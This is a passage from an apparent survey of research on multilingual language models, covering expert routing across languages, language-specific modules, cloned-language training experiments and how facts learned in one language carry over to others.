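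The model also relied on the shared maths experts to almost the same degree in all three languages. They received 0.184 of the routing weight in English, 0.183 in Chinese and 0.175 in Spanish. More than four fifths of the weight in each language therefore went to other experts. These figures cover only problems that the model solved correctly in all three languages.

Deng and colleagues then trained models to increase this similarity. They fine-tuned models on tasks in another language and, for problems that a model had solved only in English, penalised it when its routing to the task's experts differed from its routing in English. Accuracy was 2.4 points higher on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. In a test on maths, most of the benefit disappeared when they applied the penalty to every layer instead of only the middle ones.

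Other languages could also serve as the reference. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ordinary fine-tuning gave 50.0% on Japanese maths problems. Matching the routing for English raised this to 53.1%, for Chinese to 51.7% and for Spanish to 51.2%. English worked best, but the model was also most accurate in English, so this advantage does not imply that the model works through English.

### How much routing the languages share

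Languages converge in the middle layers only in relative terms. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, listed the 30 experts that each language used most across all of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The lists for widely used languages hardly overlapped with those for languages with little training text, and even English and Chinese shared few experts.

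Comparing one layer at a time gave a less extreme result. The overlap between Russian and English experts averaged 0.41 in the early layers, 0.43 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones. Between Bengali and English, it averaged 0.12, 0.22 and 0.05. The two results are compatible because a list of 30 experts covers a tiny part of the network and probably consists mostly of late-layer experts, since routing is most concentrated there. Still, Bengali and English texts differ in most of their preferred experts even in the middle layers.

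### One module per language

Developers can also build this separation into a model. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced X-MOD, which adds a small module for each language to all 12 layers of a BERT-like model. Each module, a type of adapter, compresses a token's vector from 768 numbers to 384 and expands it again. Each language's modules contain 7 million parameters, while all languages share the token table, attention heads and feed-forward networks, which contain 270 million. About 97% of the parameters used to process a text are therefore shared.

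The researchers compared X-MOD with a model that had one such module for all languages. Both models had trained on 60 languages. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a task in English, then tested it in English and the other languages. They kept X-MOD's modules fixed during fine-tuning. To test it in another language, they replaced the English modules with that language's modules.

| Task | One module for all languages | X-MOD |
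|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Picking out names | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Answering questions, first test (XQuAD) | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Answering questions, second test (MLQA) | 64.2 | 66.7 |

Swahili gained most on names, rising from 57.2 to 73.4. As the researchers added languages while keeping training per language constant, the fully shared model got worse and X-MOD did not. With only 13 languages and a short training run, however, the shared model did slightly better than X-MOD. Adding modules after pretraining did not undo the damage that competition between languages had already done to the shared weights.

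X-MOD uses the same number of parameters for any one text as the model it is compared with, but it stores far more, including about 420 million in its modules for 60 languages. The comparison therefore can't show whether separation helps in itself or only by adding capacity.

The module swap is better evidence about sharing because it can work only if the shared layers learn the task in a form that the other languages' modules can also use. The researchers also added languages later by training new modules and a new token table while leaving everything else unchanged. On the sentence-pair task, the model did about as well on these languages as when it was trained on them from the start, including those from language families new to it. The shared weights must therefore do much that is useful for languages they were never trained on.

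X-MOD separates much less of the network than the bilingual models with separate feed-forward layers, in which Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov found little transfer.

### Separately trained models

In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) went further and made each expert a complete model. They copied XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each copy separately on different languages. The copies shared a vocabulary and starting weights, but no updates from this training.

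Eight copies of the model, each trained on two languages with similar features, had an average perplexity of 11.77 over 16 languages. The original model had 14.74, and a single model that continued training on all 16 languages with the same total amount of text had 12.68. The eight copies had lower perplexity than the single model in every language. Gains on other tasks were small. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story rose from 56.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy at judging sentence pairs stayed at about 44%.

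Eight bilingual copies did better than 16 fully separate single-language copies in 15 of the 16 languages. The exception was Swahili, which was paired with Vietnamese, an unrelated language. Each bilingual copy trained for twice as long but split that time between two languages, so a suitable partner language apparently helped more than it interfered.

### What a free router chooses

Most of the models in the routing studies were trained mainly on English, which could explain their language-specific experts. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, therefore trained OLMoE further on equal numbers of documents in seven languages. They expected its routing to separate by language, but the languages came to use a wider range of experts, and routing became more distinct mainly in the final layers.

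In the last layer, languages that shared more tokens had more similar routing (correlation −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence). Grammar, language family and geography were weaker predictors. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, had similar routing, while English and Dutch, which share about 9%, did not. How the router separates languages in this layer therefore seems to depend more on written forms than on grammar, as do many language-specific neurons.

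Unlike Bandarkar and colleagues, Khandelwal and colleagues found the least divergence in the first layer. They did not adjust for how widely routing was spread, which may hide differences in early layers.

In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), further training on balanced Hebrew and English text also reduced the number of language-specific experts, almost to zero in one model. That count could miss specialisation in the last layers because it averages experts with the same number across layers, and expert 7 in one layer has no connection to expert 7 in the next.

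Routers that are not assigned experts by language thus tend to share experts across languages in the middle layers and separate languages near the output. Studies agree less about the early layers. The load-balancing penalty also affects routing. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that it spreads English, which makes up most of the training text, over many experts and leaves other languages with fewer.

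Learned routing can also reduce competition between languages without anyone assigning experts to particular languages. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how much the loss in 12 languages rose when a model learned 200. With 32 experts per layer, the rise was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model that used the same number of parameters per token and the same amount of text per language. The model with experts stored many more parameters in total, so this result, like X-MOD's, fits the view that a shortage of parameters causes most of the decline in performance as languages are added.

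### Inside a shared expert

A model can route two languages to the same expert and still process them differently, because an expert is a whole feed-forward network and French and Chinese text could activate different neurons within it. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that a typical expert responds to many unrelated narrow topics, with only some common theme. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, which gives some reason to trust experts as units of analysis. But even if each neuron has one clear function, two languages may still depend on different neurons in the same expert.

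Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that because the router's scores are W·h, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, but tokens with different vectors may too. With 64 experts, the scores depend on at most 64 directions in a vector that may have thousands of dimensions. A French and a Chinese token could therefore differ greatly in all the other directions and still go to the same experts, which read the whole vector and could process the two tokens differently.

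Researchers could test whether a shared expert does the same job in French and Chinese by patching its neurons' activations from a French sentence into the model's run on the Chinese translation.

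## What makes training produce shared circuitry

Real languages differ in vocabulary, grammar and amount of text, which confounds most comparisons between them. Researchers can remove these differences by training a model on English and a cloned language, an exact copy of English in which every token has a different ID. For instance, "dog" might be token 1,291 in English and token 3,339 in the clone, with nothing in the input to link the two numbers.

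The cloned language has the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies as the original. Researchers control how much text the model gets in each language, whether the languages share any tokens, and whether the texts in the two languages contain the same sentences. The model needs the least capacity if it learns one procedure and two vocabularies. If it learns two procedures anyway, differences between the languages cannot explain why.

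### Shared words, depth and word order

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant, then trained bilingual versions of BERT on Fake-English and a second language. When the second language was real English, transfer was almost complete. A model fine-tuned in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English.

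K and colleagues also used their clone of English, Fake-English, to test whether shared tokens bring languages' representations closer together, as Pires and colleagues suspected. They trained models on English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian, then replaced the English with Fake-English, which shares no characters with any of these languages. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian.

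Depth mattered much more. The researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant, and measured the gap between accuracy in Fake-English and accuracy in Russian. The gap was 21.6 points with one layer, 13.3 with 12 and 11.3 with 24. The number of attention heads made little difference. The effect of depth is consistent with *Tracing Multilingual Representations*, where the four-layer models had no distinct shared middle.

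Similar word order also helped, but transfer depended on it only partly. When the researchers heavily shuffled the words of both languages during training, accuracy in Russian fell from 65.7% to 53.6%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. When they replaced the Russian text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to 34.4%. Word frequencies alone are therefore not enough to align two languages, but information about which words occur together helps a lot.

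Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, scaled the experiment down so that a model trained in under 40 minutes. They trained it on a simplified English New Testament and a clone of that text, which served as the second language. They scored sharing from 0 to 1 by how often a word's or sentence's nearest vector in the other language was that of its exact counterpart.

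| Change to the model or the text | Sharing score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacement of words in training | 0.68 |
| Separate special tokens for each language | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| All three of the above changes | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model, separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |
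| Clone written in reverse word order | 0.01 |

BERT uses special tokens to mark things like a hidden word, and position vectors to encode where each token is in the sentence. The two languages normally share both, which connects them even when they have no words in common. BERT's training also replaces some words with random ones, which can come from the other language.

With most of these changes, the models predicted text about as well as before, so a network can learn two identical languages well without sharing much between them. Using different text for each language was an exception, as it made the models' predictions worse. It also halved the amount of text per language, so the fall to 0.25 may not be entirely due to the lack of matching sentences.

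The reversed clone is the most surprising case, because its grammar is a mirror image of English. Dufter and Schütze suspect that the position vectors are the cause. The first word of an English sentence becomes the last word of its reversed copy, and that word's position depends on the sentence's length. Reversal did less damage with real languages. In a model of English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text lowered English-to-German transfer from 57% to 41% and left Hindi nearly unchanged.

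### Two equal clones, or one dominant

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, used clones in models that predict the next token, as current language models do. They trained their standard model, which had 12 layers and 85 million parameters excluding token vectors, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They randomly assigned each passage to one of the two clones, so the clones shared no tokens or passages.

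They measured how much the other languages helped with

token efficiency = (tokens a single-language model would need for the same perplexity) / (tokens the multilingual model received in that language)

A value above 1 means training on the other languages helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt. The last column of the table below shows what the value would be under complete sharing, where a token in any clone would be as useful as a token in the clone being tested.

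| Mixture | Tokens in the tested clone | Token efficiency | With complete sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50% each | 600 million | 0.89 | 2 |
| Two clones, 90% and 10%; the rarer one tested | 120 million | 2.08 | 10 |
| Ten clones, 10% each | 120 million | about 1.7 | 10 |
| Ten clones, one with 50%; a rarer one tested | 67 million | 3.56 | 18 |

When the text was split equally between the two clones, a model trained on both did worse than two separate models would have done with half the text each. With a 90/10 split, performance on the common clone did not suffer, and the model did as well on the rarer clone as a single-language model trained on 250 million tokens. Sharing was still far from complete, since the 1.08 billion tokens in the common clone helped with the rarer one only as much as about 130 million more tokens of the rarer clone would have.

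The models' internals differed in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the vectors of a token and its clone averaged 0.02 when the two languages had equal amounts of text and 0.28 when one dominated. The similarity between the gradients of a passage and its cloned version was 0.07 with a 50/50 split and 0.53 with a 90/10 split. A training step on the dominant clone therefore also improved the model on the rarer one, while a step on one of two equal clones did little for the other. When Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned models on language-understanding tasks in one clone, accuracy in the other was also higher the more unequal the mixture had been.

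The advantage of imbalance grew with longer training and larger models. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model predicted *both* clones better than the 50/50 model did, even though it had only a fifth as much text in the rarer clone.

The best evidence that imbalance itself matters comes from changing only the order of the text. The researchers trained a model on 3.6 billion tokens, with the first clone supplying 90% of the text in the first half of training and 10% in the second half, so that each clone still supplied half the text overall. Perplexity was 21.5 in the first clone and 19.3 in the second, compared with 22.2 in both when the mix was equal throughout. Switching completely from one clone to the other halfway through worked badly, because the model forgot the first clone and training on it did not improve performance in the second.

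### Why a dominant language, or more languages, could help

Timing is a plausible reason why a dominant clone leads to more shared circuitry than an equal mixture, though nobody has tested this directly. In an equal mixture, the network improves on both clones at the same rate. Early on, it has no working circuitry that a second vocabulary could use, so training builds separate circuitry for each. With a dominant clone, the network develops useful circuitry before it has seen much of the rarer clone. The easiest way to improve on the rarer clone is then to move its token vectors to where the existing circuitry can use them. Schäfer and colleagues found that frequent tokens aligned more closely with their clones than rare tokens did, which is consistent with the vectors being matched gradually.

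The result with ten equal clones could have two explanations, because the mixture differs from the one with two clones in both the number of languages and the amount of text each has. More variants of a task may favour one general procedure, since ten separate procedures take up more room than two, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity leads the model to share. But a language with little text of its own also has more to gain from the others, however many there are. For two equal clones, token efficiency was 0.64 with 1.8 billion tokens each, 0.73 with 1.2 billion and 0.89 with 600 million. If it kept rising as the text shrank, two clones with 120 million tokens each might also score above 1.

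Two of the mixtures allow a fairer comparison because both had 120 million tokens in the tested clone and 1.08 billion tokens of other text. The clone did better when the other text was all in one language (2.08) than when it was split evenly among nine (about 1.7).

### English and French

Imbalance had weaker effects on real languages. Schäfer and colleagues trained the same kind of model on English and French, giving the two languages either separate vocabularies or a single one that merged identical tokens.

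| Mixture | Language tested | Separate vocabularies | Merged vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% English, 50% French | English | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% English, 50% French | French | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 90% English, 10% French | French | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 10% English, 90% French | English | 1.10 | 1.33 |

The rarer language benefited in both cases, mostly when it shared tokens with the other. But with longer training, the benefit to French shrank until token efficiency fell below 1. Having a dominant language did not make the two languages' internal states or gradients clearly more similar, and training mostly on one language and then mostly on the other made predictions worse in both. The rarer language may therefore have gained only because it had so little text. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small rely on surface patterns, which clones share completely but English and French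 do not.

### From separate neurons to shared ones

Researchers can study the timing explanation by examining versions of a model saved during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did this for BLOOM in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they collected English sentences that did and did not mention it, then translated them into the other languages. They scored each neuron by how reliably its activation distinguished the two groups, and listed the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in each language.

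Early in BLOOM-560M's training, the lists of neurons for a concept had little in common across languages. By the end, two languages shared on average about one sixth of their neurons for a concept, mostly in layers 10–17 of the model's 24. The languages also became harder to tell apart in the early and middle layers. After 1,000 steps, a simple classifier could accurately identify a text's language from any layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer and dipped again in the middle layers before recovering towards the output.

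To test what the neurons did, the researchers took neurons they had found in Spanish text, set them to their typical values for a concept, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the "earthquake" neurons made the model write about earthquakes mainly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about them, but mostly in English. The neurons apparently still represented the concept but no longer specified Spanish, so the model defaulted to its most common language. This interpretation also fits the finding that neurons found in Swahili text never produced Swahili.

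In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed the beginning of training more closely. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with half of the text in English, and saved it every 185 million tokens. They then tested it on translating single words between all pairs of languages.

The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. After about 9.5 billion training tokens, it could repeat words and judge verb agreement well, but more than half of its translations were words copied from the prompt. Even when it copied a token correctly, the resulting translation could be wrong. When asked for the French equivalent of German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"), it copied the first token, *irr*, and continued with *irréparable*. It first translated words that share no tokens with their translations after about 11 billion training tokens.

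The middle layers developed well before their effect showed in the model's answers. Körner and colleagues took layers 10–15 from earlier versions of the model and placed them between the first and last layers of the final version, without further training. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens into training, about halfway through the run, the combined model reached 90% of the final version's accuracy. Much of the later improvement must therefore have come from the layers before and after the middle. The final version translated only 32% of words correctly, so these results cover just the early part of a model's development.

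Shared tokens played a limited role in the experiment. The model first learned to translate words that look alike across languages, partly by copying them, but translating other words required a different mechanism. Surface overlap may therefore help a model early in training without being what the languages eventually share.

### The compression account

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the change in BLOOM as compression. On this account, a model first memorises each language separately, with one set of neurons for "house" and another for *casa*. As its capacity runs short, training merges the sets, because one concept linked to words in several languages takes up less capacity. Dufter and Schütze had proposed much the same for BERT, arguing that nothing forces a network with spare capacity to combine the languages.

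This predicts that larger models should share less, or start sharing later. In Dufter and Schütze's experiment, the larger model did share later, mostly after it had begun to overfit its tiny corpus. Its lower final score is less convincing evidence, because it matched sentences at least as well as the small model and did worse only on single words, and because it had a different learning rate. The clearest evidence is that when the languages had separate position vectors, sharing collapsed in the large model but only weakened in the small one.

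Other studies do not find that larger models share less. In K and colleagues' 12-layer models, the performance gap between Fake-English and Russian fell from 18.9 points with 4 million parameters to 13.3 with 133 million. Kesen and colleagues' larger model aligned its languages better in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did.

Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, varied both size and the point at which a model grows. Their method also uses the word "cloning", but for copying a network's weights to make it wider, not for copying a language. They compared three models, each of which first learned English and then trained on English and 12 other languages:

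- a small model with 180 million parameters;
- a copy of it that they enlarged to 572 million parameters just before the multilingual training;
- a model that they enlarged to the same size earlier, so that it did the last part of its English training at full size.

Alignment was measured by how often a sentence's vector was closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the translation's language. The model with English training at full size ended up the most aligned. The small model kept the most language-specific representations, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the compression account predicts. The model that was enlarged just before multilingual training was well aligned at first, but its alignment later fell to about the small model's level or below. The two larger models still performed almost identically on language tests.

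Size alone therefore does not determine sharing. The result fits the idea that a dominant language helps because training on it builds circuitry that the other languages can use, since the best-aligned model had used its full width for English before it was trained on the other languages. But this is only one comparison, and Glocker and colleagues did not set out to test that idea.

In a more careful version of the compression account, the pressure to share circuitry depends on a model's capacity relative to how much it has to learn. Dufter and Schütze's larger model had the dimensions of an ordinary BERT but learned from only 228,000 words of English and their copies. They note that a model of that size would have no spare capacity if trained on 104 Wikipedias. Models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens may be short of capacity at any practical size. The pressure would have to come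 mainly from the limited number of weights, since Bafna and colleagues proved that representing extra languages takes very little additional width. But nobody has yet shown that capacity drives the change in BLOOM. Riemenschneider and Frank observed when neurons became shared, and did not vary the model's capacity.

### What translated text adds

Developers often add translated sentence pairs to the training data, hoping to align a model's languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) describes four models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text.

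The proportion of pairs made almost no difference by the end of training. All four models, including the one without pairs, represented English and Finnish similarly in the middle layers. In each model, about 51,000 of 132,000 neurons barely distinguished the two languages. Pairs may have sped up alignment early on. During the first 20,000 steps, when the models were pushed to continue English stories in Finnish, the model with 5% pairs wrote the most coherent continuations relative to its normal Finnish.

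Dufter and Schütze found much more sharing when both languages contained the same sentences, but they tested something different. Their model benefited from the languages covering the same content, though it never saw a sentence beside its copy. Leino and Tiedemann varied how often the model saw a translation beside the original. All four of their models got at least 5% of their text from the translation datasets, so even the one without pairs may have seen both halves of many translations separately. Ordinary web text may also contain translations that the filters missed. Leino and Tiedemann's experiment shows that deliberately adding pairs helps little, but it doesn't show that a model could align languages whose texts had nothing in common.

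Leino and Tiedemann also found that the number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at the start of training and then rose for the rest of it in all four models. Riemenschneider and Frank, by contrast, found that neurons became more shared. Both results can be true because the researchers looked at different neurons. In BLOOM, Riemenschneider and Frank chose neurons that represent a concept and checked whether other languages used the same ones. In the English–Finnish models, Leino and Tiedemann counted neurons whose activity reveals the language, and the most revealing were in the first and last few layers. A model should show both trends if its middle layers are becoming shared while the layers around them specialise. Even at the end of training, only 3–4% of neurons identified Finnish text with an average precision of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

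Training may also just make neurons better detectors of whatever they respond to, including language. Leino and Tiedemann doubt that the number of language-specific neurons measures alignment well, and their results support that doubt, since the number kept rising while the middle layers stayed aligned.

### Why equal clones seem to share less than real languages

When Schäfer and colleagues trained on equal amounts of two identical cloned languages, learning one hardly helped with the other. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found shared features in a model trained on equal amounts of four real languages. This difference is surprising because identical languages should be easier to combine than different ones.

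Anchor words, the tokens that languages have in common, are one possible reason. Real languages share many of them, while Schäfer and colleagues' clones shared none. When the researchers let two equal clones share even a small part of their vocabulary, predictions improved significantly. K and colleagues showed that anchor words are not essential, but their models had other links between the languages, such as BERT's special tokens and random replacements. They also made Fake-English from English Wikipedia, so the two languages covered the same topics and perhaps the same articles. Without these links, a few anchor words may matter much more.

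The number of languages could also contribute to shared circuitry. Equal clones helped one another when there were ten of them but not when there were two, although the amount of text per clone explains part of that difference.

Much of the puzzle comes from comparing different measures. Token efficiency measures whether text in one language can replace text in another. Equal amounts of English and French scored 0.82 to 0.91, about the same as equal clones, so real languages do not share more by this measure. In the model with four languages, the same features were active in each language. This is a different measure, because features can be active in two languages without making learning in one useful for the other. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) examines a third, whether a model can recall a fact it learned in another language.

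Equal clones can also look aligned if researchers examine only the internal states. In layer 4, the states for matching passages had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in the 50/50 model and 0.96 in the 90/10 model. By layer 10, the figures were 0.46 and 0.90. The similarity of 0.88 doesn't show that the clones shared concepts, because Schäfer and colleagues did not report the similarity of unrelated passages, which could also be high. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, even unrelated English and Finnish sentences had much more similar states in the middle layers than elsewhere.

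Training a model on a second language as well as English changes its English concepts, on average most in the middle layers. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages. They aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay between opposites, such as whether "wedding dress" was nearer to "red" or to "white". Adding a second language moved these concepts more than changing the random starting weights did. These results held even when both models had seen the same amount of English. Shared concepts would produce this pattern, because Chinese or French text would reshape the concepts that English uses. Interference could also produce it if the languages had separate concepts but competed for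 the same weights.

Activation patching could help determine whether equal clones share concepts. The test inserts a state from a run on one clone into a run on the other. If the patch changes the content of the prediction but not its vocabulary, the clones share concepts, and token efficiency does not detect the sharing. If it has no sensible effect, the network has learned the language separately for each clone.

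## Whether facts and trained behaviour carry over between languages

If a model uses one procedure for all its languages, whatever it learns in one should be available in the others. Someone who speaks English and French can read about a new spice in English and then describe it in French. Researchers have tested whether models can likewise learn a fact in one language and use it in another, and whether behaviour that developers train in English, such as avoiding abusive language, also appears in other languages.

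### Facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model had probably read in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German. They produced 384 questions from these articles, translated each into the other 11 languages, and had people check the results.

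They report two scores, overall success and transfer. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the test language. Transfer is the same share, but counted only among questions the model answers correctly in the source language. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in German, the source language, and 39 of those 60 correctly in Korean, its overall success is 39% and its transfer score is 65%.

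GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0%. Leading models of early 2025 thus failed on about a third of the facts they had answered correctly when the question was asked in another language. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 23.5%. These scores may overstate transfer, because the training data may still have included a fact in the second language even if Wikipedia had no article on it in that language. Transfer also varied by direction, and for Gemini 2.0 Pro it averaged 79% from Hindi to other languages and 60% from other languages to Hindi.

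Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific help:

| Added to the prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The source language and the article's title | 75.8% |
| Text from the article, in the source language | 96.0% |

When the prompt included the article's text, the model handled the change of language almost perfectly. It could therefore understand the questions and express the answers, and its main difficulty was retrieving the facts from its weights.

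*Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) reports a similar result for Punjabi, which is written in two scripts. Leading models given worked examples in one script kept almost all of the benefit when working in the other, though Llama-3.2-11B-Vision lost about a third of it in one direction.

### Invented facts in known doses

Nobody knows how often a given fact appears in each language in a commercial model's training data. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice from celery stalks". For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 short texts in each language, stating the fact in different ways.

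Researchers trained models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages and mixed texts stating a set of facts into the training data. The facts formed 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of exposure counts (0, 20, 100 or 1,000) in the two languages. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language.

For a test in language A, the researchers fitted

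accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B. The coefficient β_A is the gain in accuracy from one exposure in the language of the test, and β_B is the gain from one exposure in the other language. Their ratio gives the equivalence score:

equivalence score = 100 · β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in language A, and 0% means reading it in language B doesn't help. In one English–Arabic run, with the test in English, β_A was 0.00049 and β_B was 0.00000312. On this fit, 1,000 English texts raised accuracy by 49 percentage points and 1,000 Arabic texts raised it by 0.3, for a score of 0.64%. The published scores average the two directions.

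| Training set-up | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | |
| Two copies of English with different tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| Two copies, 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% | |
| Two copies, 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% | |
| Two copies, 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% | |
| Two copies, identical embeddings at the start | 78.6% | |
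| English and Arabic, with word-wise translation | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, with word-wise translation | 23.3% | |
| English and Arabic, with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% | |

In the smaller models, almost nothing carried over between English and either Arabic or Russian. Two cloned copies of English did no better, which differences in grammar, culture or data quality cannot explain. Even when both copies used the same training text, apart from the invented facts, the score was only −0.1%. Scores slightly below zero reflect noise.

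The researchers compared the two copies' embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens. Matching tokens had almost unrelated vectors, with a similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. A linear map fitted to 80% of the token pairs raised the similarity of the rest to 0.56. The model had apparently learned much the same structure twice without connecting the two versions.

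### How much the vocabularies must share

Tying gives two matching tokens the same numbers in part of their embeddings. Tying a fifth of each embedding had little effect, while tying half restored most of the transfer. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could then change freely, the score was 78.6%, so training had moved some of the pairs apart.

Sharing a few whole tokens worked better than sharing a small part of every token. When the clones shared only the most frequent 2% of their vocabulary, which made up half of the running text, the score was 59.9%. The score was also higher when the shared tokens were more frequent. With 8% of the vocabulary shared, it was 66.9% if those tokens made up 69% of the text and 51.7% if they made up 47%.

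Natural languages benefited much less. In an English–Arabic model, the researchers replaced only the Arabic words that corresponded to a single English token. The shared tokens made up 47% of the English text and 35% of the Arabic text, yet the score was 1.6%. Mixing words from both languages within documents gave 2.2% at best, and penalising the model for representing matching passages differently gave 2.5%.

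### Writing Arabic with English tokens

Word-wise translation goes further by replacing Arabic words with English ones while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, so "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words have the same English translation, one gets a number, such as "dog1", so that a program can convert the text back. Words missing from the dictionary are written phonetically in Latin letters.

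This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. To check whether meaning mattered, the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word was matched with an unrelated English one. The score fell to 3.0%, even though the two languages still shared tokens. Spelling all the Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them gave a score of −0.3%. Both controls also put unfamiliar names into Latin letters, so more similar spellings of the invented names probably don't explain the gain.

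The benefit was uneven. For Arabic, the score was 17.9% when the model read a fact in Arabic and answered in English, but 7.3% in the other direction. Gaber and colleagues point out that much of the English vocabulary never appears as the translation of an Arabic word. The method also made Arabic texts about 30% longer in tokens, so the same amount of training covered fewer of them.

The clones show that separate tokens are enough to stop facts from carrying over between languages. But even without that barrier, transfer between natural languages is far from complete. Imperfect word matches and differences in grammar could explain the remaining gap.

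### What the equivalence score leaves uncertain

The measurements are noisy. The English–Arabic score was 0.9%, with a 95% interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so differences of a few points mean little. The gain of 11.7 points from word-wise translation, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.1, is more certain because the researchers compared both models on the same resampled facts. Each set-up was trained only once, so these intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

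A straight line also fits the learning of facts poorly, because the first few exposures teach much more than later ones. As an alternative, the researchers fitted

accuracy = a·log(N_A + s·N_B + 1) + b

where s is the number of exposures in language A that one exposure in language B is worth. This curve fits better, but it puts the English–Arabic score at 0.15% without word-wise translation and 0.49% with it. The researchers prefer the straight line because a, b and s can compensate for one another, which makes s hard to interpret.

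The two methods' results differ less than these figures suggest. A score of 0.49% means that 1,000 Arabic texts are worth about five English ones, and on this curve five texts produce roughly a quarter of the gain from 1,000. But the measured effect of model size depends on the method. From the smaller model to the larger, the English–Arabic score rises from 0.9% to 5.9% with the straight line but falls from 0.15% to 0.09% with the curve.

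The facts were also simple, each linking one name to one attribute, and every model had only two languages. A second set of facts, about people with common first and last names, gave similar results, with 1.3% for English and Arabic and 8.7% with word-wise translation. The rarity of the invented names is therefore less likely to have caused the failure, though the second test was noisier.

### Whether larger models share more facts

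Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PreAlign*, found that larger models transferred facts from English to other languages better. They trained models on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens each of Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian. They taught the models invented facts in English, then tested whether the models gave the correct statement in another language a higher probability than three false ones. Average accuracy across the four languages was 26% with 150 million parameters, about what guessing would give. It rose to 38% with 400 million and 47% with 1.3 billion.

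Gaber and colleagues object that a larger model learns all facts better, so its accuracy in Chinese could rise even if it could still recall in Chinese only the same small fraction of what it knows in English. The equivalence score avoids this problem by dividing by the gain from exposures in the test language. The objection limits what the figures prove, but a model that kept its facts strictly separate by language would stay at 25% whatever its size, so the larger models must have carried over some facts.

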